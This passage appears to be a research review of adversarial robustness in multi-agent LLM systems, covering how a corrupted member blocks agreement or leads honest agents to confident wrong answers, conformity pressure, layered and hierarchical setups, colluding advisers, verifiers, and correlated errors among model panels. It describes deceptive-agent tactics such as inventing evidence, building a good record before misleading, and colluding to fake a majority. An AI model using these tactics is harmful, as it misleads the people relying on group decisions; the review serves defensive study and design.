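A model's success without an attacker is a poor guide to how well it resists one. Groups of Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 12B both agreed about 95% of the time without an attacker, but the trained attacker reduced agreement to 21% for Qwen2.5-32B and only to 75% for Gemma 3 12B. Ju and colleagues trained the attacker against imitations of Qwen3.5-9B, so its results on the other six models show how well one attack transfers. An attacker trained for each model might be more effective.

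Blocking agreement in the Qwen3.5-9B group took little skill. A program that named a random position each round cut agreement to 30.4%, about as much as the prompted model did. A program that always named the end of the line farthest from the honest members cut it to 24.4%. In this game, the prompted model's arguments seem to have added little to the confusion that erratic positions cause on their own.

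More time helped only partly. With four to eight honest members and 50 rounds, 62% to 66% of attacked runs still ended without agreement, compared with 36% to 48% of runs without an attacker. Which members the attacker could communicate with made more difference. When five honest members could communicate only through the attacker, agreement within 20 rounds fell from 24% to 2%. When the attacker could talk only to one stubborn member at the centre of the network, agreement rose from 80% to 88%.

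### When the attacker wants a particular outcome

Ju and colleagues also had an attacker argue for an assigned wrong option in debates with three honest copies of Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU-Pro exam questions. After three rounds, the majority answer of the honest members was right 25.6% of the time, compared with 69.1% without an attacker. In at least 68.5% of the debates, most of the honest members chose the attacker's option. Copies of the same model often failed to agree when an attacker tried to block agreement, but they frequently agreed on a wrong answer when the attacker argued for one.

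The two experiments differed in more than the attacker's goal. The debate ended in a vote after a fixed number of rounds, so it could not time out, and the attacker had less opportunity to block a decision. The exam questions also had right answers, which should have made the honest members harder to sway than in a game where every number is equally good.

In naming games, where no answer is better than another, committed members can change which answer a group agrees on. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired members at random and had each choose a name. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. The experimenters started some groups in complete agreement on one of two names, then added committed members that always used the other. The whole group switched once there were enough committed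 members, but with fewer, both names stayed in use.

The share of committed members needed to overturn a name depended on the model and the name, ranging from 2% of the group for Llama 3 70B (one member in 48) to 67% for Llama 2 70B. The models leaned towards one of the two names, and committed members could more easily move a group towards that name. With Llama 3.1 70B, groups that started on the weaker name switched without any committed members. An attacker whose goal matches a model's existing bias may therefore need very few committed members.

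Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with 24 members and ten names. The twelve models tested included both of those that Berdoz and colleagues used, so the results can be roughly compared. With Qwen3-8B, committed members had to make up 30% of the group to overturn an established name in at least half of the runs. The threshold was 40% for Qwen3-14B and 20% for Qwen3-32B. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, even 40% was not enough.

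In the number game, corrupted members made up at most a third of the group. A minority of that size would probably not have overturned an established name among copies of Qwen3-14B, but it might more easily influence a group that has not yet settled on anything, as at the start of the number game. A corrupted member in a debate can also argue for its choice, whereas the committed members in these naming games only repeated a name.

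Without committed members, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B settled on a common name in every run of Bin Tareaf, although they often failed to agree on a number. One likely reason is that members running the same model tend to prefer the same names. When Bin Tareaf also shuffled the list of names separately for each member, seven of eight models still always reached agreement, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. A shared preference helps less in the number game, where each member starts with its own random number. The naming game was also easier to pass, because it allowed up to 3,000 paired meetings and required names to match in only 95% of the last 50. The failures in the number game are therefore partly due to its rules.

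### Larger groups and newer models

Agreement also becomes harder as honest groups grow, at least when every member has to give the same answer. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked networks of 4, 8 or 16 uncorrupted models to agree on either 0 or 1. Each model could talk only to its neighbours. Success ranged from 67% for Llama 4 Scout to 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 85% of the time in these networks. In larger networks, its performance on this and four other coordination tasks declined steadily and was close to zero at 100 members.

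A group can score near zero even when almost all its members agree. If each of 100 members independently ends on the common value with probability 0.97, all 100 do so only 5% of the time, compared with 61% for a group of 16. A system that needs two thirds of the votes would still reach a decision nearly every time. The fall at 100 members is therefore more relevant to tasks that need every member to match than to votes with a lower quorum.

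Grötschla and colleagues also found that members generally accepted what their neighbours told them, including mistakes. In one run, four copies of o4-mini had to choose coordinators for their network, and three of them had agreed on a plan. In the last round, the fourth wrongly announced that the other three had no links to one another and that it should be the only coordinator. Two of the three accepted this and changed their answers, although it contradicted what they had already worked out, and the group failed. The fourth member was honest, but an attacker could send the same confident message.

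The attacks on number games described above used GPT-4o and open models of up to 32 billion parameters, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models reach numerical agreement in some settings. In *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), groups of GPT-5.4-Mini reached consensus in 9 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 in 11 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 14. When each member could communicate only with its neighbours in a ring, they needed 17, 13 and 18 rounds respectively.

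For newer models, agreement can depend heavily on whether members share their reasons. *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) gave groups of four GPT-5.6 or Claude 5.5 models a staffing problem in which each member knew one relevant fact. Unlike the number games, this problem had a correct answer, and members were not told to agree. When members shared their numbers and explanations, they ended within one worker of each other on every role in 223 of 240 runs. When they shared only numbers, they did so in 21 of 240. When they shared numbers with a fixed sentence that contained no facts, they never did, so the explanations probably helped because of the facts in them rather than because they added text.

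A harder version gave six members facts that included a duplicated contract and a cancelled one. Even with explanations, the members agreed in only 100 of 240 runs. In 72 runs, they disagreed but their median answer was correct. A rule that required agreement would have produced no decision in those runs.

These results suggest that current models would deadlock less often on real questions than in number games, because the games leave out facts that could help members agree. Sharing reasons also gives a corrupted member a way to steer the group, for instance by inventing a fact that only it claims to know. Gao did not test this, since every group member was honest.

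## When does a corrupted member lead the group to a confident wrong answer?

Unlike the number games, some questions have a right answer that an honest member may already know. A corrupted member then has to talk the honest member out of it. If this works, the group returns a wrong answer instead of deadlocking. Most of the honest members support that answer, and the final vote looks like any other clear majority.

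### How one false claim becomes a majority

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) includes the transcript of a debate in which a corrupted member led the group to a confident wrong answer. Three copies of GPT-3.5 had to explain why C and C++ programs are prone to buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The right answer was that some of the languages' standard functions do not check the length of text. The experimenters had told one copy to argue for a wrong option about external memory.

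Both honest copies answered correctly at first. After reading the corrupted member's argument, one of them switched on the grounds that the wrong option was "a more encompassing answer". The other kept the right answer for that round, but it then saw two replies supporting the wrong option, each with its own explanation. Neither reply showed that the corrupted member had persuaded the copy that switched. A final vote counts only the letters members choose, so the two count as separate judgements.

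Converting an honest member does more damage than the corrupted member's own vote, because it takes a vote from the right answer and adds one to the wrong answer. If all the honest members start with the right answer, a corrupted member in a group of three loses two to one, and a single conversion reverses the result. In a group of seven, it loses six to one and needs three conversions to win.

In the seven-member example from the discussion of thresholds, the corrupted member could only vote. If it can also argue, and talks each honest member out of a right answer with probability 0.2, each honest member's chance of being right falls from 0.8 to 0.64. The table gives the resulting rates of false agreement. The last column assumes instead that the argument sways all the honest members on 20% of questions and none of them on the rest.

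| Quorum | Own vote only | Conversions independent | All converted or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.9% | 37.3% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 12.9% | 21.4% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 20.1% |

At quorum 4, independent conversions add about 27 percentage points to the rate of false agreement, while the corrupted member's own vote adds about 7. If conversions are independent, raising the quorum to 5 still prevents many wrong answers, but 30% of the answers the group then returns are wrong, compared with 2.5% when the corrupted member can only vote. If one argument sways everybody, the quorum makes little difference, as with shared errors. Real debates probably fall between these two cases, because each conversion adds another message supporting the wrong answer for the next honest member to read.

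### How often debaters give in

Amayuelas and colleagues measured the effect of one corrupted member, using 100 questions from each of four tests: MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and Scalr (questions before the US Supreme Court). Three copies of a model debated for three rounds and then took a majority vote. The researchers gave one copy a wrong answer to defend and reminded it in every round not to give way. The attack lowered the group's accuracy by between 10% and almost 40%.

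The corrupted member votes for the wrong answer from the first round, so the change in accuracy between the first and last rounds mostly reflects how the discussion affected the honest members' answers. The table shows this change in percentage points.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | Scalr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | −29.6 | −20.0 | −22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 | −25.4 | −23.2 | −14.4 |
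| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 | −23.2 | −11.8 | −9.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 | −8.6 | −9.0 | −10.6 |
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −6.0 | −5.6 | +8.8 |

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports that discussion can lower accuracy even without an attacker, so some of these losses may come from ordinary mistakes. But agreement with the corrupted member rose in all groups except those made up of GPT-4o agents, where it fell.

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, report that a single persuasive member caused a similar loss of accuracy, 10% to 40%, and raised consensus on incorrect answers by more than 30%. The rise in consensus matters more here because it shows that honest members converged on the same wrong answers, whereas accuracy can also fall when an attack only scatters the votes.

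Techniques that developers use to improve answers can also strengthen false arguments. Amayuelas and colleagues let the corrupted member draft several arguments and send the one that a separate model ranked as most convincing. On TruthfulQA, the loss between the first and last rounds grew from 25.6 to 32.4 points for GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o went from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 5.0. According to Kraidia and colleagues, looking up documents, even poor ones, can also make a flawed argument more credible.

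A member can persuade others without being accurate. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, where no member was corrupted, Grok 4.20 was among the least accurate of the three models and changed its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases. Yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when changing a verdict. In *SLMJury* (2026), peers that were wrong but not corrupted swayed a correct small model in 35% to 40% of the cases that began with a disagreement.

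Stronger models resist a lone attacker better. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) had a leader calculate the pressure loss in a water pipe while an adviser insisted on a wrong constant in the friction formula. They ran each condition at least 30 times. Even when its instructions warned it about misleading advice, GPT-4o mini rejected the wrong answer in only 47% of runs, and without the warning it accepted the wrong answer every time. GPT-4o and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, never accepted it. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning models hold on to their initial beliefs more firmly, but that they persuade others far more effectively when they share their reasoning. A strong corrupted member could therefore mislead weaker peers by sharing its reasoning.

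A model that resists the attacker can still be wrong. In the runs of Wiesmeier and colleagues, GPT-4o reached the correct pressure loss only 62% of the time, because it made errors of its own. The type of error the adviser made also mattered. GPT-4o mini usually rejected an obviously wrong formula for the stiffness of a beam, but was misled far more often when the adviser used the right kind of formula with the axes swapped. In half of the runs of a division problem, it accepted a result that was wrong only by a rounding error.

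### Pressure from a unanimous group

Once a corrupted member has converted several peers, the remaining honest member is outnumbered. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested this situation by having one model answer 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, each after six scripted peers had all given the same answer. The design follows Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people answered simple questions after hearing a group agree on a wrong answer.

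The measure was the share of questions that a model answered correctly alone but wrongly in the group. In one condition, the peers simply gave a wrong answer. In another, they answered earlier questions correctly before answering the last one wrongly.

| Model | Wrong peers (%) | Wrong peers with a good record (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 95.3 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.1 | 54.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7 | 28.4 |
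| Qwen2-72B | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 15.3 |

GPT-4o was hardly swayed by one corrupted member in a debate, but it abandoned about a quarter of its right answers when six peers unanimously disagreed with it. Peers with a good record had more influence on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, but less on Gemma 2 and the two smallest models. A corrupted member could therefore gain influence over some models by answering honestly for a while.

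When peers with a record of wrong answers gave the right answer, Llama 3 70B rejected it on 69.9% of the questions that it could answer correctly alone. Suspicion can therefore make a group get questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right, and an attacker that discredits honest members might do as much harm as one that wins their trust.

The number of peers who agreed mattered more than the length of their record. For Llama 3 70B, that figure fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when only three of the six peers shared an answer instead of all six, but by only about 7 points when the record was shortened from five rounds to one. A dissenter does not always help, though. With Qwen2-72B, conformity to peers with a good record rose by about ten points when one of the six disagreed with the others.

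Asking a model why it changed its answer is an unreliable way to find out whether the group swayed it. When Weng and colleagues questioned models about answers that had followed the group, Llama 3 70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2-72B in 7 of 260. Asking models to reconsider their answers had mixed effects. When peers had a good record, it cut Llama 3 70B's conformity from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%.

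These rates probably overstate what happens in an ordinary debate, where a model commits to its own answer before reading the others'. A single corrupted member also starts without supporters, so the rates apply to a late stage of the persuasion route or to a group of colluding attackers.

### Layers, chains and hierarchies

In some groups, members pass text forward instead of debating. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested a layered mixture of seven models. Three models answer a request, three more read those answers and write improved ones, and a final model combines the improved answers into one reply. The models don't vote, so a deceptive member can influence the result only through what it writes.

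On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general requests, a judging model compares each reply with one from an older version of GPT-4. Llama 3.1 70B won 38.1% of these comparisons alone and 49.2% as the final model of the mixture, after an adjustment for length. Wolf and colleagues then instructed one member of the second layer, Llama 3.1 405B, to argue for the opposite conclusion and allowed it to invent evidence. The win rate fell to 37.9%, so one deceptive member in seven cancelled the whole benefit of the group. A smaller deceptive model did less harm. Replacing an honest Llama 3.1 8B with a deceptive one in the same position lowered the win rate by 7.0 points, compared with 11.3 for the 405B model.

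The loss was larger on QuALITY, a reading test with four options per question. In the most vulnerable version, each member saw only part of the passage and the final model saw none of it. Accuracy was 92.8% with honest members and 44.3% with one deceptive member in the second layer. This setup is close to a worst case because the final model could not check the members' claims. When every member except the final model saw the whole passage and Llama 3.1 70B combined the answers, one deceptive member lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%.

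The false content did more harm than the missing information. Removing the deceptive member raised accuracy by 15 to 45 points, even though the group also lost that member's part of the passage.

Honest members can also pass on false arguments from deceptive ones. With three deceptive members and Llama 3.1 70B as the final model, accuracy was 64.2% when the deceivers filled the second layer and 23.2% when they filled the first. When they filled the first, the final model received answers only from honest members, which had both the passage and the right answer but still repeated enough of the false arguments to mislead it. Deceivers in the second layer were less effective partly because they had read honest answers first. When Wolf and colleagues withheld those answers, deceivers closer to the end did more harm.

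In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of organizing a group, testing two existing systems for each with one faulty member at a time. The systems had two to five members, ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, and worked on programming, arithmetic, translation and evaluating texts. A faulty member lowered performance by 23.7% in chains, where each member hands its work to the next; by 10.5% in flat groups, where members exchange messages as equals; and by 5.5% in hierarchies, where a higher-level member receives the others' work.

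Hierarchies may do better because they have a second answer to compare. In one of the hierarchical systems, two debaters argued before a judge and only one of them was faulty, whereas in the chains the only programmer was faulty. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to a higher-level member that sees several versions of the answer. In the main comparison, they also left the judge honest. When they corrupted other senior members, such as the one that gives the instructions, programming scores fell further than when they corrupted the member that carries them out, so a hierarchy does not protect the group against a faulty senior member.

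Errors did the most damage when they were hard to notice. Performance fell most in programming, by 22.6%, and least in translation, by 4.7%. Mistakes in what the code did lowered performance more than mistakes in its syntax. In one case, the other members noticed a bug but then overlooked it after the faulty member added a code comment saying it had fixed it. Obvious errors sometimes improved the result because they prompted another check, which also caught an older mistake.

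### Colluding advisers and the effect of a verifier

Several corrupted members can create a false majority without persuading any other member. In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (Bashir, Han and Shamszaman, 2025), four assistants recommended the same wrong treatment to a model acting as a doctor, on 50 questions about common medicines. The main experiment used Llama 3.3 70B. The doctor gave a wrong prescription in 98% of cases, both when instructed to respect the majority and when left to reason independently. A scripted doctor that accepted the assistants' advice whenever more than three agreed was necessarily wrong every time.

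The 98% figures are weak evidence of persuasion. Bashir and colleagues counted any departure from the reference answer as a successful attack, including a different dose of the right drug, and gave no figure for the same doctor without colluding assistants. In preliminary trials with only two assistants, the independent doctor failed and the doctor told to follow the majority did not. Peer pressure should have produced the reverse. Ordinary dosing errors would explain this result, and Bashir and colleagues note that these errors were common even when the independent doctor named the right drug.

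They then added a verifier, a separate agent that checks the doctor's prescription against medical guidelines and overrules it if they differ. Errors fell to zero. But the verifier had the reference answers used to mark the test, so the result shows only that a perfect check after the discussion stops a false consensus. A real verifier may have an outdated guideline, or none for the case. If a verifier independently caught 90% of wrong answers, it would cut false agreement in the seven-member example with independent conversions from 37.3% to 3.7% at quorum 4. A verifier that relied on the same faulty drug guide as the panel would catch far fewer.

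Huang and colleagues tested two checks that don't need an answer key. They told members to challenge the work they received, and they added an inspector that read and corrected every message. In a three-member programming chain, one faulty member had lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3. The inspector alone raised it to 74.4, and both checks together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. This is better evidence for a verifier, although it comes from code, where a careful reader can often work out whether a program is right. The group also depends on the inspector not being corrupted, because it can rewrite every message.

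### More members, more rounds and speaking order

Adding honest members dilutes the corrupted member's vote, but each new member also reads the corrupted member's argument. Amayuelas and colleagues varied the group from two to six members on TruthfulQA. Larger groups were more accurate overall, yet their accuracy fell over the rounds by about as much as that of smaller groups. Wiesmeier and colleagues saw no steady improvement with more advisers. Groups with five or six advisers more often failed to decide within the five-exchange limit, even when few or no advisers were misleading.

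Extra rounds helped even less. Amayuelas and colleagues extended the debate to nine rounds and found that honest members that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. In one two-member system examined by Huang and colleagues, conversations with injected errors lasted an average of 11.6 rounds when the final program failed and 8.9 when it passed. Longer discussions mostly reflected harder problems. Kraidia and colleagues also conclude that adding members or rounds does not reliably reduce the harm.

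Groups seldom recover once the majority is wrong. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), which had no attacker, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of such cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%. More discussion can also make a group look surer than it should, even when every member is honest. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debate raised agreement among copies of Qwen2.5-7B from 73.0% to 83.5% on hard arithmetic, but the group was less accurate than when its members revised their answers alone.

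Speaking order can matter as much as numbers, but experiments conflict on whether a corrupted member is more dangerous when it speaks first or last. Wiesmeier and colleagues gave a leader one honest adviser and one misleading adviser. The leader was misled in 30% of runs when the misleading adviser spoke first, and never when it spoke second. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found the opposite with a member that had received false information. Others adopted its answer in at most 17% of cases when it spoke first, and in 24% to 62% when it spoke last. The difference may be due to the first experiment's setup, in which a single leader made the decision and expected bad advice. Until this is settled, a designer can collect every member's first answer before showing any of them, so that no member speaks first.

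### When the group has to answer

None of these attack experiments let the group choose to abstain. Amayuelas and colleagues took the most common answer after the last round as the group's. The final model in the layered mixture always wrote a reply, and the medical model always prescribed. In the exam debates of Ju and colleagues, the instructions required each member to end every message with a single option letter, so a member that had become unsure could not show it in its vote. Wiesmeier and colleagues did record runs with no decision, but these were timeouts.

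Forcing a group to answer turns some possible deadlocks into errors. In the seven-member example with independent conversions, 57% of questions end in a four-to-three vote. A simple majority rule gives an answer in all of these cases, and 43% of those answers are wrong. With a quorum of 5, the same questions would produce no consensus, and the system could pass them to a person. Reported accuracy losses therefore combine cases where the corrupted member persuaded most of the group with cases where it only divided the group and the voting rule forced an answer.

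An abstention rule based on the final vote would catch only divided groups. If the corrupted member has persuaded everyone, the vote is unanimous and the system does not abstain. The first-round answers can still reveal the problem. In the buffer-overflow debate, two of the three copies began with the right answer, and a system that had kept those answers could have flagged the reversal for review.

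## How much does agreement among honest models prove?

A corrupted member has to convert fewer honest members when some of them already share a wrong answer. In a group of seven with a quorum of five, a wrong answer needs four honest votes besides the corrupted member's own. If all six honest members start with the right answer, the attacker has to convert four of them. If three already favour the same wrong answer, it has to convert one, and if four do, it only has to vote. An attacker that can choose when to act could wait for such questions. The group's resistance to attack therefore depends on how often honest models make the same mistake, and so does how much their agreement proves when there is no attack.

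### What one vote adds

A vote is evidence for an answer if the vote is more likely when that answer is right than when it is wrong. Suppose each member of the pharmacy panel correctly classifies 80% of dangerous drug combinations and 80% of safe ones. A member then votes "unsafe" with probability 0.8 for a dangerous combination and 0.2 for a safe one. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so one "unsafe" vote multiplies the odds that the combination is dangerous by 4.

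Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the general rule that members' likelihood ratios multiply if their votes are independent once the truth is fixed. Five "unsafe" votes, each with a ratio of 4, multiply the odds of danger by 4⁵, or 1,024, which turns even odds into a probability of 99.9%. In a four-to-one vote, the dissenter cancels one of the four, which leaves a ratio of 64 and a probability of 98.5%. But if only one combination in 100 is dangerous, five "unsafe" votes raise the probability of danger to about 91%.

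A plain vote count is the right summary only if all members are equally accurate. A vote from a member that is right 95% of the time carries a likelihood ratio of 19 (0.95/0.05), compared with 1.5 (0.6/0.4) for a member that is right 60% of the time. The more accurate member's vote outweighs seven votes from the weaker members, whose ratios multiply to only about 17 (1.5⁷).

Copied votes add no evidence. If four members repeat the first one's answer, the five votes together have a ratio of 4, and the probability of danger is 80% instead of 99.9%, although the tally is the same. Partial dependence also greatly weakens the evidence. In the earlier example where all honest members make the same error on 5% of questions, the ratio for five unanimous votes falls from 1,024 to about 6, because nearly all unanimous wrong answers from five members now come from the shared error. This is slightly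 lower than the ratio for two unanimous votes, which is about 7.

Debate creates this kind of dependence. Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 method that they credit to Huang and colleagues. It reconstructs who read whose messages and tests whether each member would have voted differently without them. The method gives less weight to votes that change. In the buffer-overflow debate, a converted copy's vote would lose most of its weight, and the wrong option would have little support beyond the attacker's own vote. The method cannot find errors that members had before the debate, because removing the messages would not change those votes.

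### Nine judges, about two votes

A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes a group of k correlated voters is worth: k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). φ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

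The models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 sentence pairs. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8%. On two similar tests, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy hardly helped.

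Some of these errors may be differences of interpretation, because the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed on. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed on the label, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes.

Unanimity was still informative. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% of the rest. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% of the unanimous answers would have been wrong, but 9.1% were.

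The effective number of votes is an average, and groups with the same number can differ in how often every member fails at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and any two of them err independently. If all three err independently, they all fail on 12.5% of questions. But the same conditions can hold when, on every question, either exactly one model or all three are wrong, and then all three fail on 25% of questions. The formula gives three effective votes in both cases.

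*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures it on 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. A vote can't return a right answer that no member gave, so no voting rule could have scored above 94.8%. These joint failures may not all be false agreements, because the models may have given different wrong answers.

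### When do wrong answers scatter?

If models fail on the same question but give different wrong answers, their disagreement shows the designer that something is wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* studied this with a panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model solved each problem once without seeing the others' work, and a program compared only the final answers.

The paper derives a law that predicts the panel's accuracy at each level of agreement from three numbers. These are the members' average accuracy a, the average correlation of their errors ρ, and the probability s that a model which errs picks the one wrong answer that the others also tend to pick. In the law, each question has a random difficulty, and the spread of difficulties produces the correlation. For M models, the probability that all of them give the same wrong answer is

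sᴹ × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)], where k = 1/ρ − 1.

Everything after sᴹ is the probability that all M models are wrong, and sᴹ is the probability that they all choose the common wrong answer when that happens. If four models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are wrong on 0.16% of questions. With a correlation of 0.5, all four are wrong on 7.0%, but if s is 0.5, they give the same wrong answer on only 0.44%. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and the models agree on the wrong answer in the full 7.0% of cases. Unanimity is therefore weak evidence when models judge prescriptions as "safe" or "unsafe".

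The same distribution of difficulties shows how correlated errors help an attacker. In the seven-member example with one corrupted member and a quorum of 5, independent errors gave false agreement on 1.7% of questions. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same 80% accuracy, false agreement rises to 14.9%, even if the corrupted member persuades nobody. The share of questions on which it needs to persuade at most one honest member rises from 10% to 21%. Correct agreement also rises, from 65.5% to 71.5%, while the share of questions with no consensus falls from 32.8% to 13.6%. A designer who tracked only how often the group reached a decision would think the group had improved.

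On the seven tests in *LLMs as a Jury*, the law's predictions were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for accuracy and 0.9 points for unanimous error. To get this close, the law needed the measured shares of several common wrong answers. With a single value of s, it predicted that the panel would be unanimously wrong on 41% of MMLU-Pro questions, but the true figure was 14.3%. The law also needs a few hundred questions with known answers from the same subject, and it assumes that no member is corrupted.

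### Coverage against accuracy

The table shows what the panel gained by answering only when enough members agreed. All figures are percentages. The first five tests cover mathematics, from school problems (GSM8K) to hard competition problems (AIME).

| Test | Accuracy, all questions | Coverage, 4 of 4 agree | Accuracy, 4 of 4 agree | Coverage, at least 3 agree | Accuracy, at least 3 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
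| GSM8K | 97.3 | 93.5 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.6 | 85.0 | 99.5 | 94.2 | 98.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4 | 53.4 | 92.5 | 71.8 | 88.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 33.3 | 100 | 50.0 | 100 |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3 | 20.0 | 100 | 40.0 | 100 |
| GPQA | 36.9 | 13.1 | 76.9 | 31.3 | 69.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8 | 48.0 | 70.2 | 77.7 | 55.9 |

On the mathematics problems in MATH-500, requiring unanimity cut the error rate from 4.4% to 0.5%, and the panel still answered 85% of the problems. The perfect scores on AIME are weaker evidence, because each of the two tests has 30 problems and the panel was unanimous on only 10 in one and 6 in the other. Agreement also worked for code when the program compared the outputs of the members' solutions. When all four solutions gave the same outputs on a set of test inputs, 95.2% passed further tests, compared with 52.9% when the outputs differed.

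On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, accuracy was much higher when the models were unanimous, but many of their shared answers were still wrong. All the models agreed on about 26 GPQA questions, and six of those answers were marked wrong, so the true accuracy of unanimous answers there could plausibly be anywhere between 58% and 89%. Two of the six were right answers in a format the grading program did not recognise. In each of the other four, the models had all made the same assumption. On one question, for example, all four models gave a chemical energy per mole where the reference answer was per gram.

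The overall scores on these two tests are also oddly low. Chen measured 85.0% on MMLU-Pro questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a member of the panel that scored 45.8% here. A gap that large suggests that the way the study posed or graded the questions lowered the panel's score considerably. The true upper limit on unanimous accuracy may therefore be higher than 70% or 77%.

The format of a question affects agreement in two opposite ways. Chen asked models the same 79 GPQA questions as multiple choice and as free response. At least one model answered each question correctly as multiple choice, but every model got the same ten questions wrong as free response. Listing the options makes it more likely that some model finds the right answer, but it also makes models that err more likely to give the same wrong answer, because they have fewer to choose from than in free response.

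### Repeating one agent

A developer with only one model can run it several times and check whether the runs agree. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 HotpotQA questions, each requiring facts from more than one document. Each model attempted every question ten times, working as an agent that could search for documents and read them.

Taking the most common answer from three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points. Answering only when all three runs matched worked much better for three of the four models.

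| Model | One run | Majority of three | All three match | Coverage when all three match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

On the 48.1% of questions where five runs matched, GPT-5 was right 90.2% of the time. Mehta attributes the weak effect of voting to early mistakes. An agent that searches for the wrong person at the second step tends to keep pursuing that person to the end, and other runs often do the same. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the runs took nearly the same steps and their majority answer was wrong, so neither voting nor filtering can remove those errors.

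The five-run rule mostly picks out easy questions. Judging by the figures for GPT-5, a single run would have been right on about 70% of the questions the rule left unanswered. The unanswered questions still need a person or a better method.

Agreement between runs of the same model can also be a poor sign that an answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often but were slightly more accurate. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step cut the error rate of its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and they answered from memory, whereas the agents in the HotpotQA test could look things up.

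### The same answer for different reasons

A vote on final answers ignores how members reached them. Suppose three members all say that two drugs are unsafe together. One says the first drug raises the level of the second, another says it lowers that level, and the third says both drugs strain the kidneys. The first two reasons contradict each other, so at least one is wrong, even if the verdict is right. The third is compatible with either and, if true, supports the verdict on its own.

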